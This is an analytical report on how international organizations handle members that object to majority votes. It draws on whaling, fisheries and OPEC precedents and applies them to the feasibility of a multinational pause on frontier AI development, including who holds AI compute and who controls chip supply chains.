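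The United States, which had provided roughly 15 percent of the WHO's money, formally left in January 2026. In May 2025 the other members had already cut the planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth, agreed to pay 20 percent more in dues, and adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an agreement so broad and binding might have been impossible with the United States in the negotiations.

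That is possible, but governments had been negotiating the text for three years before the American notice, and the United States took part for most of that time. The governments also put off the hardest question, how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses should benefit from the resulting vaccines. Talks on the WHO agreement were still going on in October 2026, when the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against a separate UN declaration on pandemics, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Are Going To Kill Us'* (2026).

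In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 more international bodies. According to Good Authority, only six are formal intergovernmental organizations, and the rest include forums, funds and commissions. Some have no member states, so the United States can't withdraw from them. Leaving even six would be unprecedented, since the United States had left only 18 organizations in its history and never more than two in a year. In September it also withdrew from a European anti-corruption watchdog, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

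Few of these departures followed a particular defeat. The listed bodies work largely on development, the environment and gender, which the administration opposes funding. Good Authority suggests that the administration also wants to please voters who dislike such programmes. The bodies lose money and expertise, and it is too early to tell whether any will change to win the United States back. The administration stayed in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where the United States has far more influence over decisions.

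The United States has won concessions from inside the UN. *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts* (Lachter, 2026) reports the administration's claim that it secured over $1 billion in cuts in six months, including $550 million from peacekeeping, which all 193 members approved. But the UN was already short of cash, partly because the United States had paid its dues late or not at all. Withholding money gave the United States influence that it would have lost by leaving.

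### How often leaving works

US cases are a poor guide to what happens to most states. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) treat withdrawal as brinkmanship. They counted 387 withdrawals, which involved 127 countries but only 90 of the 534 organizations. About two-thirds of these withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change.

States seldom achieved deep reforms by leaving. About half of those that left came back, but that is a poor measure of success. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, when other members were trying to take away its vote because of apartheid. It came back in 1993, as apartheid was ending, though the organization had not given way.

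Counts of withdrawals leave out successful threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, NATO's other members sped up their planned increases in military spending after Trump threatened to leave, and the United States stayed.

Organizations usually survive the loss of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organizations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found no general link between withdrawals and an organization's death. Of the 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member, only five eventually died. The United States left twelve organizations between 1919 and 2011. All survived, and it rejoined six.

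They also found that an organization was less likely to die after a powerful member left. But the main estimate covers only the year after a departure, and fewer than one organization in a hundred dies in a given year. With about 100 such departures, we would expect less than one death in that year even if leaving had no effect, and the size of the estimate implies that there were none. This is weak evidence that the departures helped, although checks over longer periods gave mostly similar results.

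After a founding member left, an organization's risk of dying in the next year was about five times the usual. This estimate must rest on a handful of deaths, and sometimes the departure and the death had the same cause. For example, founding members left the International Tin Council, which tried to hold up the price of tin, when new technology and outside producers were already making that impossible.

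In Slapin's game, *e* includes the damage to a leaver's reputation. Credit and risk analysts rate countries as riskier after they withdraw, other states sign fewer treaties with them, and they are less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. That last penalty doesn't apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat. According to a chapter of *Exit from International Organizations*, the material losses from leaving economic organizations are limited on average, partly because states choose to leave where they have substitutes.

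### What makes a majority hold firm

The majority can most easily ignore an objector when it can get nearly everything it wants without the objector's cooperation. France and Germany could link their currencies without Britain in 1978. In September 2026 the UN voted 164 to 1, with the United States opposed, to adopt a map projection that shows Africa's true size (Cirrone 2026, *United Nations votes 164-1 for Equal Earth map*). The map works as well without American support, so the other countries risked little by adopting it.

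A majority also holds firm when it doubts that the objector would leave or thinks leaving would hurt the objector more than submitting. The World Bank's members could approve 112 loans over American votes because the United States did not threaten to leave or stop paying over them. Thatcher accepted majority voting in 1986 when the alternative was a single market without Britain.

A majority may refuse a concession, even when it has much to lose, if granting it would encourage others to ask for the same. After voting to leave the European Union in 2016, Britain wanted to keep many of the benefits of the single market without accepting free movement of people. The other members refused, although they were losing one of their largest economies and budget contributors. Support for the Union then rose in other member states, whose voters could see how difficult leaving was.

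The fear of imitation has some basis, though most withdrawals don't lead to others. When Britain left UNIDO in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. After the United States left in 1996, taking a quarter of the budget with it, UNIDO cut staff and reorganized, and Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms. An organization that refuses a departing member's demands may therefore still have to make changes to keep the others.

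Members also have little reason to give way when no concession would keep the objector. This is the top row of the second table, where the laggard leaves even with a veto. The WHO came close to this in 2025, because the American decision to leave depended much more on who was president than on anything the other members had voted for.

A majority sometimes cares more about a decision than about keeping the member that objects to it. This was true of UNESCO's majority when it admitted Palestine in 2011, and of the whaling commission's when it kept its ban on commercial whaling and Japan left. Admitting a state is also hard to reverse or to do partially, so after the vote UNESCO's members had no compromise to offer the United States. The ILO's members could address several American complaints without changing the PLO's status, which made it easier for the United States to return.

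## What happened when members voted to stop a profitable activity?

UNESCO's members could admit Palestine whatever the United States did. A vote to halt or cap an activity, by contrast, achieves little unless the states engaged in it comply. An objector's outside option is to continue the activity, which requires no new partners or rival organization. Continuing may become more valuable once everyone else stops, because the objector then has fewer competitors.

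No organization has ever voted to pause AI development. The closest precedents concern whales, fish and oil.

### The whaling vote of 1982

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), founded in 1946, sets catch limits for its members. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for and against. In the early 1960s whalers killed more than 70,000 whales a year, and several species came close to extinction. From 1972 the United States and conservation groups campaigned for a moratorium, and many states that hunted no whales joined the commission.

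Shortly before the vote, Japan, backed by the Soviet Union, warned that a ban would break up the commission and set off a free-for-all, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982). The commission still passed the moratorium on 23 July 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to the record of a US congressional hearing (1982). It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted no. The moratorium cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season, which gave whalers more than three years to wind down.

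The commission's founding treaty includes an objection procedure. A member that objects to a new limit within 90 days doesn't have to obey it. Once one member objects, the others get extra time to do the same, so nobody has to accept a restriction that a competitor has escaped. Several fisheries bodies have similar procedures.

The objection procedure changes the bargaining described in earlier sections, because the majority can adopt a rule over a member's objection but can't impose it on that member. Whaling states could remain members without giving up whaling, so they had little reason to leave over the vote, and the majority had little reason to soften the ban to keep them. Without the procedure, Japan's warning might have had more influence.

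Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru withdrew its objection the following July, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

### Four ways to keep whaling

Japan's objection did not last. Under US law, if a country's citizens undermined the IWC, the US government had to cut that country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. Japan's large catches off Alaska were worth much more to it than whaling. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and the United States would not impose the penalty. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the penalty was mandatory, but in 1986 the US Supreme Court sided with the government by five votes to four. Japan then withdrew its objection. Statista also attributes the withdrawal to the threat over fishing grounds.

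The United States soon lost this leverage because it was reserving more and more of the fish off Alaska for its own fleet. By 1988 it had none left to offer Japan, but by then Japan could not file a new objection.

Instead, Japan used a treaty exemption that lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, with no limit on the number. Japan began with 273 minke whales in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season and was taking more than 1,200 whales a year by 2005, and it sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan skipped one season and then started a new programme.

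Norway kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling after 1987, under pressure from the United States and others. For the next five years it took only a few whales, for research. In 1993 it resumed the commercial hunt. The US government formally found that Norway was undermining the commission, but President Clinton chose not to impose trade sanctions. Norway's commercial catch grew from 157 whales in 1993 to 736 in 2014.

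Iceland could have exempted itself from the moratorium by objecting in 1982, but it did not. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the commission in 1992. After leaving, it could legally hunt as it liked, but it caught no whales for more than a decade. International trade restrictions had largely closed the market in Japan, its main customer. In 2002 Iceland rejoined on condition that the moratorium would not apply to it, and the other members accepted this by a margin of one vote. It resumed research whaling in 2003 and commercial whaling in 2006.

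The 1982 vote was a stop vote, one needed to halt an activity that would otherwise continue. Since then, members that want to hunt legally under the commission's limits have needed a permission vote, because the limits stay at zero unless three-quarters of the votes are for raising them. Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened* reported that in 2006 the whaling states and their allies passed, by 33 votes to 32, a resolution calling the moratorium unnecessary. Their majority was too small to lift the ban.

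In 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission reopen commercial whaling and adopt measures by simple majority. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, and Japan said it might reconsider its membership, Courthouse News reported. Japan left at the end of June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day.

### How many whales the vote saved

The table combines commercial and research catches from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. It excludes illegal catches, as well as hunting by indigenous communities, which the moratorium doesn't cover. It counts each Antarctic season's catch in the year the season began.

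| Year | Japan | Soviet Union or Russia | Norway | Iceland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 3,028 | 379 | 116 | 6,361 (including 69 by South Korea) |
| 1991 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 0 | 639 | 39 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | 0 | 454 | 152 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 270 | 0 | 581 | 148 | 999 |

The whale catch fell by 95 percent in five years. It then rose as the holdouts found ways around the ban, but in 2022 it was still 84 percent below its 1986 level. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or a little over 1,100 a year.

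These figures probably understate the fall, because some whaling states had already stopped by 1986. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, says Norway caught an average of about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban, five times its catch in 1986.

But the vote only partly explains the decline in whaling. Catches had already fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s, because whales had become scarce and the commission had lowered its limits. Demand was falling too. Japan consumed more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962 and only a few thousand tonnes a year by the 2010s. Norway's whalers regularly catch fewer whales than their government allows, and in 2022 they took 581 of a permitted 917. The Soviet Union never withdrew its objection, but it ended its commercial hunt in 1987, and Russia has not resumed it.

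Japan's departure is the oddest episode because its catch fell by more than half after it left, from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022. The research exemption is open only to members, so Japan lost its legal cover for hunting in the Antarctic and confined itself to its own waters. The Antarctic hunt had also needed large subsidies and caused constant friction with Australia and New Zealand. Leaving let the government drop it and tell supporters that commercial whaling was back.

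### The halibut quota of 1995

Greenland halibut, also called turbot, live on both sides of the boundary of Canada's fishing zone, 200 miles off Newfoundland. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing beyond that boundary. Like the whaling commission, it can set limits by vote, and members can object to them.

In the late 1980s the European Union, acting mainly for Spain and Portugal, used its right to object to almost all of NAFO's limits and set its own, which in one year were ten times as high, according to *From Conflict to Cooperation*. Spain and Portugal caught more than five times their assigned quotas of cod and flatfish in 1989. Their fleets still often caught less than the EU's own limits allowed, because fish were running out. Canada closed its main cod fishery in 1992, and more than 40,000 Canadians lost their work. The European boats turned to halibut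 in deeper water.

In September 1994 NAFO set the first overall limit for halibut, 27,000 tonnes for 1995, less than half of what fleets had caught the year before. The EU had wanted a higher limit but accepted this one, and the members then met in Brussels to divide it. The minutes, in NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995), record the bargaining in unusual detail.

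Canada claimed 75 percent based on its past catches. The EU claimed 75.8 percent based on the last three years, when its boats had caught most of the halibut. The EU later lowered its claim to 69 percent, and Canada lowered its claim to about 60.

The EU's representative repeatedly asked the chairman not to hold a vote, saying that he couldn't predict the consequences, that Canada would be responsible for them and that European boats would never leave the fishery. When Norway asked what would happen without a decision, the chairman said everyone could fish until the 27,000 tonnes were gone. This suited the EU, whose boats were already fishing. Canada, whose season didn't start until summer, estimated that EU boats had caught at least 3,000 tonnes in January alone.

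Canada insisted on a vote. The members voted six to five, with two abstentions, for a Cuban proposal that gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the EU 3,400. Japan's delegate said he had weighed the proposal against the EU's plan and the chaos of no agreement.

A Canadian member of parliament complained in a speech on openparliament.ca that NAFO normally sought consensus because members could object. The EU did object and awarded itself 18,630 tonnes, according to ICSF's *The turbot war*. This was the 69 percent share it had asked for in Brussels.

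So far, this resembles Norway's whaling, but Canada then used an outside option of its own. On 3 March 1995 it banned Spanish and Portuguese boats from fishing for halibut on the high seas off its coast until the end of the year. Six days later, Canadian patrol ships chased and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from land and arrested its captain. The EU called this "a lawless act". Spain sued in the International Court of Justice, but Canada had prepared for that in May 1994 by excluding such disputes when it accepted the court's jurisdiction. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998), the court decided that it could not hear the case.

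The two sides settled within six weeks of the seizure.

| | Canada (tonnes) | European Union (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 1 February | 16,300 | 3,400 |
| EU's own quota after objecting | | 18,630 |
| Settlement for 1995 | up to 10,000 | about 11,000 |

The Canadian figure and the control measures come from the European Community and Canada's *Agreement constituted in the form of an Agreed Minute* (1995). The EU figure, a 41 percent share, comes from Down To Earth's *Canada and the European Union silence their cannons*. From 1996, Canada and the EU would propose that, outside the Canadian zone, the EU get ten tonnes for every three that Canada got.

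The EU ended up with roughly three times the quota the vote had given it, though still much less than it had claimed by objecting. It also agreed to put observers on all its boats in the area and satellite trackers on about a third. Canada gave up much of the quota it had won by one vote, repealed its ban on the Spanish and Portuguese boats, and offered to pay for observers on other NAFO members' boats.

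Both sides kept the total of 27,000 tonnes. They had fought over who should bear the reduction, and neither wanted the halibut to collapse as the cod had. *Lessons from the "turbot war"* (2020) reviews the game theory of shared fish stocks, which suggests compensating states for restraint with money or trade concessions instead of arguing only about quotas. It also suggests that the state that cares most about the fish should set the rules and compensate the rest. Canada did little of that before the vote and offered to pay for observers only afterwards.

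### Oil and the price of staying out

OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, limits its members' production to keep the price of oil up. Important decisions require unanimity, so its members have never outvoted anyone. Since 2016 it has also made agreements with Russia and other producers as part of OPEC+.

Oil is the clearest example of why a cap on an activity makes continuing it attractive. In an invented example that ignores production costs, five countries can each produce 10 units, and the price is 130 minus twice their total output. They agree to cut production to 7 units each.

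| Countries that ignore the cap | Price | Income of each that ignores it | Income of each that obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | | 420 |
| One | 54 | 540 | 378 |
| Two | 48 | 480 | 336 |
| Three | 42 | 420 | 294 |
| All five | 30 | 300 | |

Each country earns 300 if none obeys the cap, but a country that ignores the cap while the other four obey it earns 540. The others' restraint nearly doubles the value of its outside option. In the first section's five-state example, by contrast, the objector got 5 outside whatever the others did.

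The cap can survive one country leaving, because the other four still earn 378 each, more than the 300 they would earn without it. It can survive a second departure too, but a third would push the last two countries below 300, and they would abandon the cap. A country that foresaw this would rather stay and earn 336 than leave and earn 300.

In July 2021, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used a formal veto in OPEC+, whose other members needed its consent to raise output gradually and extend their agreement. OPEC+ calculated each country's cut from a baseline. The UAE's was 3.17 million barrels a day, although it had spent heavily on raising its capacity well beyond that, and it refused its consent unless the baseline rose to 3.8 million. Two weeks later it got 3.5 million, starting in May 2022, and several other producers also got higher baselines.

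The 3.5 million is close to halfway between the old baseline and the demand, and the EU's share of the 1995 halibut was close to halfway between its quota under the vote and the quota it set itself. The outside option principle from the second section does not predict this. But two cases prove little, and negotiators may ask for more than they want because they expect to split the difference.

Other members left OPEC. Qatar left in January 2019, during a Saudi-led blockade of the country, and said it wanted to concentrate on natural gas. It had produced only about 2 percent of OPEC's oil. Angola left in January 2024 after rejecting a quota of 1.11 million barrels a day. Its ageing fields have since produced about that much or less, so leaving has not let it produce much more.

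The UAE was able to use its outside option. On 28 April 2026 it announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The Maritime Executive's *UAE Exits OPEC, Casting Shadow Over the Oil Cartel's Future* called this a major blow to the group. The UAE said it wanted to expand its capacity, and the International Energy Agency expects it to produce more than 5 million barrels a day next year, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. Its quota was about 3.4 million barrels a day at the end of 2025.

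The UAE could use its veto to block a new agreement, as in 2021, but not to raise its own quota, which required everyone else's consent. It could leave without that consent.

The UAE had grievances besides quotas. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes years of growing tension before the decision to leave, and the Russian journal Внешнеэкономические связи (2026) reported in *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* that the UAE felt other Arab states had not protected it properly from Iranian attacks.

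The UAE's exit could cut OPEC's share of world crude oil production from 35 to 31 percent, according to Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Three months after the exit, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) found the remaining members surprisingly able to act together, though still arguing over quotas. This roughly matches the example's prediction for one departure, but a few months is a short time to judge by.

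Saudi Arabia has another way to deal with a holdout. In March 2020, as the pandemic cut demand, Russia refused to join further cuts. Saudi Arabia raised its production sharply, and the price collapsed. In April, Russia and the other producers agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest reduction ever. In the example's terms, Saudi Arabia moved everyone to the bottom row, where carrying on brings only 300. It could do this because it had spare capacity and could produce oil cheaply, but it still lost a great deal of money. The pandemic would have brought prices down anyway, so the Saudi move explains only part of why Russia changed its mind.

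### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of the states that voted for the whaling moratorium had no whaling fleets, so they gave up nothing by supporting it. In an AI consortium, members with little compute could likewise vote to pause AI development while giving up little.

Every whale spared is a gain, so the whaling ban achieved most of its purpose even though four states partly evaded it. A pause meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI system might achieve very little if one well-equipped member carried on. A shrinking market also helped the whaling ban, while demand for AI is growing quickly. Iceland stopped hunting for years because it had nowhere to sell the meat. An AI developer that went on alone would have customers at home, and foreign governments would find it harder to keep out a digital service than a shipment of whale meat.

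In the halibut dispute, Canada could enforce the vote because the fishing took place on the high seas near its coast. Data centres stand on their owners' territory, so entering one by force would mean attacking another state. The halibut case also had an agreed total catch, so the two sides could compromise on how to share it. Members of a consortium could divide a cap on compute in a similar way, but a complete halt would be harder to compromise on.

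Of these cases, oil production caps come closest to matching the incentive to keep developing AI during a pause, but AI is the harder case. A country that ignores an oil cap loses its advantage when the others resume production, whereas a lead in AI might outlast the pause. Saudi Arabia's method of raising its own output would not transfer well either, because the paused members would have to start developing AI again and so abandon the pause they had voted for.

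Japan's withdrawn objection offers a more promising model. The United States controlled access to fish that Japan valued more than whaling, and could withhold it with little harm to itself. The pressure worked without anyone boarding a ship or breaking a treaty, but only while Japan still had access to American fish. To make a member with most of the compute keep to a pause in the same way, the others would need to control something it couldn't replace before the pause ended.

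## Which states could carry on alone if an AI consortium paused?

How easily a member can replace an organization depends partly on what the organization does. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* applies to international cooperation an idea from industrial economics, that some markets support many competing firms while others tend towards one. An unhappy member can credibly threaten to leave if rival bodies, single governments or private donors can do the same work, and the organization then has to adjust or risk becoming irrelevant. But if the work favours one large body with nearly universal membership, members have no better alternative, and the organization can resist their demands for decades.

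Lipscy compares the World Bank with the IMF. Donors of every size can give development aid, so the World Bank has many competitors. Crisis lending favours a single body because the lender has to monitor every country's financial system, raise large sums at short notice and give governments political cover for unpopular conditions. The two organizations are otherwise much alike. Governments founded them at the same conference, and they have nearly the same members and similar weighted voting.

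In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, began pressing the World Bank and the IMF for more votes, more Japanese staff and recognition of its ideas about development. It threatened to withhold contributions if they refused. It got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy tested the argument more widely in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) and found that voting shares adjusted more readily at the World Bank than at the IMF, where the votes of Germany, Italy and Japan have long lagged behind their economic weight.

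The Japanese case is useful because the country and its tactics were the same in both institutions. But IMF quotas affect how much a member can borrow as well as its votes, which may explain part of the IMF's rigidity.

A state with good alternatives doesn't always win concessions. Before the United States first left UNESCO, it asked the other members to require the main contributors' support for decisions. They refused, and in Lipscy's account serious reform came only in 1999.

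### Does frontier AI have room for rivals?

Lipscy's theory applies to AI only by analogy. Developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, is extremely expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Most governments couldn't match that, so for them a consortium would resemble the IMF in having no good substitute.

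Lipscy also counts national and private alternatives as competition, and private companies already develop frontier AI. A government with such companies on its territory has a working alternative when it joins. The consortium could therefore be irreplaceable for most members but not for one or two.

An AI pause would need wide membership to work, but wide membership wouldn't deter members from leaving. A member that leaves the IMF loses access to its loans, whereas a member that left an AI pause could develop AI while still benefiting from the others' restraint, as a country that ignores an oil cap does.

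### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of where AI chips have gone, based on customs records and domestic production data. An older estimate, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only the large systems in its dataset.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
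| Performance of AI supercomputers, early 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as lower bounds, because China discloses little about them. Smugglers have also brought in chips that US export controls prohibit. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute. If the 10 percent in the table missed all the smuggled chips, China's true share would be closer to 15 percent.

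China can't easily make up its shortfall in AI compute with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

No other country is close to either, partly because of limited electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would use about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. These countries could still build a few gigawatt-scale sites and host frontier developers, but they would struggle to match a national build-out like America's.

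### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, US developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Government testers have found similar gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

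Later evidence conflicts on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026) reports that by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had just added harder engineering and research tasks to the index, and Kimi had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version.

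The choice of test matters a great deal because, when most models score near the top, a difference of 3 percent can reflect months of development. The gap also varies by skill. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) examined an earlier Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

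China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States by Epoch AI's count, but its models are only months behind. A state evidently doesn't need most of the world's chips to keep developing AI near the frontier.

It is harder to judge how much faster or slower the follower would progress if the leader stopped. If the United States paused and China kept up its recent pace, China would catch up in about seven months. But Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and during a US pause they would have no newer American models to learn from. If China paused and the United States didn't, the American lead would grow by a month every month.

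Other countries can at least use the models that Chinese developers release. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) notes that Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. A small member of a consortium could therefore leave and still run a fairly recent model, but it couldn't build the next one.

### How long it takes to start from nothing

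A member without large data centres would have to build them before it could carry on alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. For the large facilities it tracks, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the fastest gigawatt-scale project, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aimed for 12 months.

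These are mostly American projects with ready access to chips, money and power, so a country starting without them would probably take longer. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site designed to match the current record would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that caps training compute. Finke chose this period because members would want to be able to leave before an outsider could finish a comparable data centre, and the fastest frontier build so far took around four months. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

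A consortium member with its own data centres could resume work the day its notice period ended, when most other members would barely have begun to build theirs. Four months' notice would give the others time to make it an offer to stay, but not to replace the capacity they would lose.

### Who can cut off the supply

Even the United States doesn't make everything its data centres need. US companies design most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Japanese companies supply much of the specialized chemicals and manufacturing equipment. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory in AI chips.

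Belfield compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

The states that might join a consortium therefore differ in what they could do during a pause.

| During a pause, the state could | States | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Continue frontier development alone | United States; China, with far less compute | Chips, data centres and developers |
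| Deny others an input | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Lithography, materials and equipment, memory, chip manufacturing |
| Do neither | Most others, including Britain and France | Some data centres and researchers, and access to published models |

The rows overlap a little. The United States can also deny inputs to others, as its export controls on China show. Britain or France could cut off power to a data centre on its own soil, even if an American company owned it. Taiwan, the most important supplier, might not be a member and so might have no vote, because China objects to its joining intergovernmental organizations.

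### What withholding can and can't do

A supplier state such as the Netherlands has a weak outside option because it would have no frontier AI to develop if it left a consortium. It gets its influence from making another state's outside option worse. In Voeten's model of the Security Council, this would make acting alone less attractive to the superpower. The supplier state could help keep a pause in place, but it wouldn't have the informal veto of a member with most of the compute.

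Withholding chips also works slowly, because those already installed keep running. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a member's stock of compute would otherwise have grown at that rate, and the supply stopped on the first day of the pause, then a year later the member would still have about 40% of the compute it would have had without the cutoff.

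| Time without new chips | Compute, as a share of what it would have had |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

The member would barely notice over a short pause. A refusal to sell lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, since TSMC could keep using the machines it has, though they need maintenance.

China's experience points the same way. The United States and its allies have denied it the best chips and lithography machines for years, yet it has stayed within months of the frontier. The test is imperfect because China could buy weaker chips legally, smuggle better ones and learn from American models. A complete cut-off would set it back further. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

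Supplier states may not want to use this power either, because their companies would lose their best customers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their security, and ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington some control over where they can be sold.

A supplier state that wants a pause may also be unwilling to act first. Suppose a successful pause is worth 5 to each of the four supplier states, and any one of them could secure it by cutting off the United States, but would lose 8 through lost sales and retaliation. None would do it alone. If they agreed beforehand to share the loss equally, each would lose 2, for a net gain of 3. These numbers are invented, and the example depends on each supplier wanting the pause. One whose economy depends on selling AI chips might vote against it.

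### Governments and the companies that own the chips

Governments don't own most of the compute counted under their countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Some of their data centres are abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

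The US government would have to stop these companies to comply with a pause, but it could carry on just by leaving them alone. A government that couldn't stop them might tell the other members that it had no choice, much as the Treasury could point to Congress in 1995 when it wanted the IMF to lend more to Mexico.

Events in 2026 make that excuse less convincing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

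So the government can act quickly against a leading developer when it wants to, but it restricted finished models for less than three weeks. A pause would mean stopping several companies from training new ones, perhaps for years, while they kept paying for data centres built for that purpose. The companies would have strong reasons to fight a pause in court and in Congress.

### How joining changes the alternatives

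The three-way division above describes states before they join, and membership could change it. In Belfield's proposal for a joint project between the United States and its allies, the main reason to join is access to advanced chips, and the last step before any agreement with adversaries is to merge the remaining projects into the joint one. Members that did this would have fewer resources of their own to fall back on.

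Suppose three countries have 70, 20 and 10 units of compute and put all of it in one site, hosted by the largest. If the project broke up and the host kept everything, it could continue with all 100 units, while the other two would have none. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment it can't take back and the others can then demand better terms. Pooling would strengthen the host's informal veto, even if its share of the votes were no larger than its original share of the compute.

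Model weights work differently, because a member can copy them without depriving anyone else. If every member held a copy, the two smaller countries could leave with the consortium's best model, though without the chips to train its successor. If the only copy stayed at the shared site, they would leave with only their staff. Engineers who had worked on the project would bring home valuable knowledge, but they would need a laboratory there to use it.

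Joining the consortium could improve a small member's outside option or destroy it, depending on where the chips are and who holds the weights. A small country with no chips has little to lose, but one with a moderately successful national programme has more reason to keep its chips at home, or to insist on shared control of the hardware before moving them.

Finke assumes that members can't shut down one another's data centres, and thinks great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others. Finke is unsure how much a state with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states that lack it. If it would gain little, the most capable member would have the least to fear from breaking its word.

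### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two states that could carry on alone, have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to pause. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

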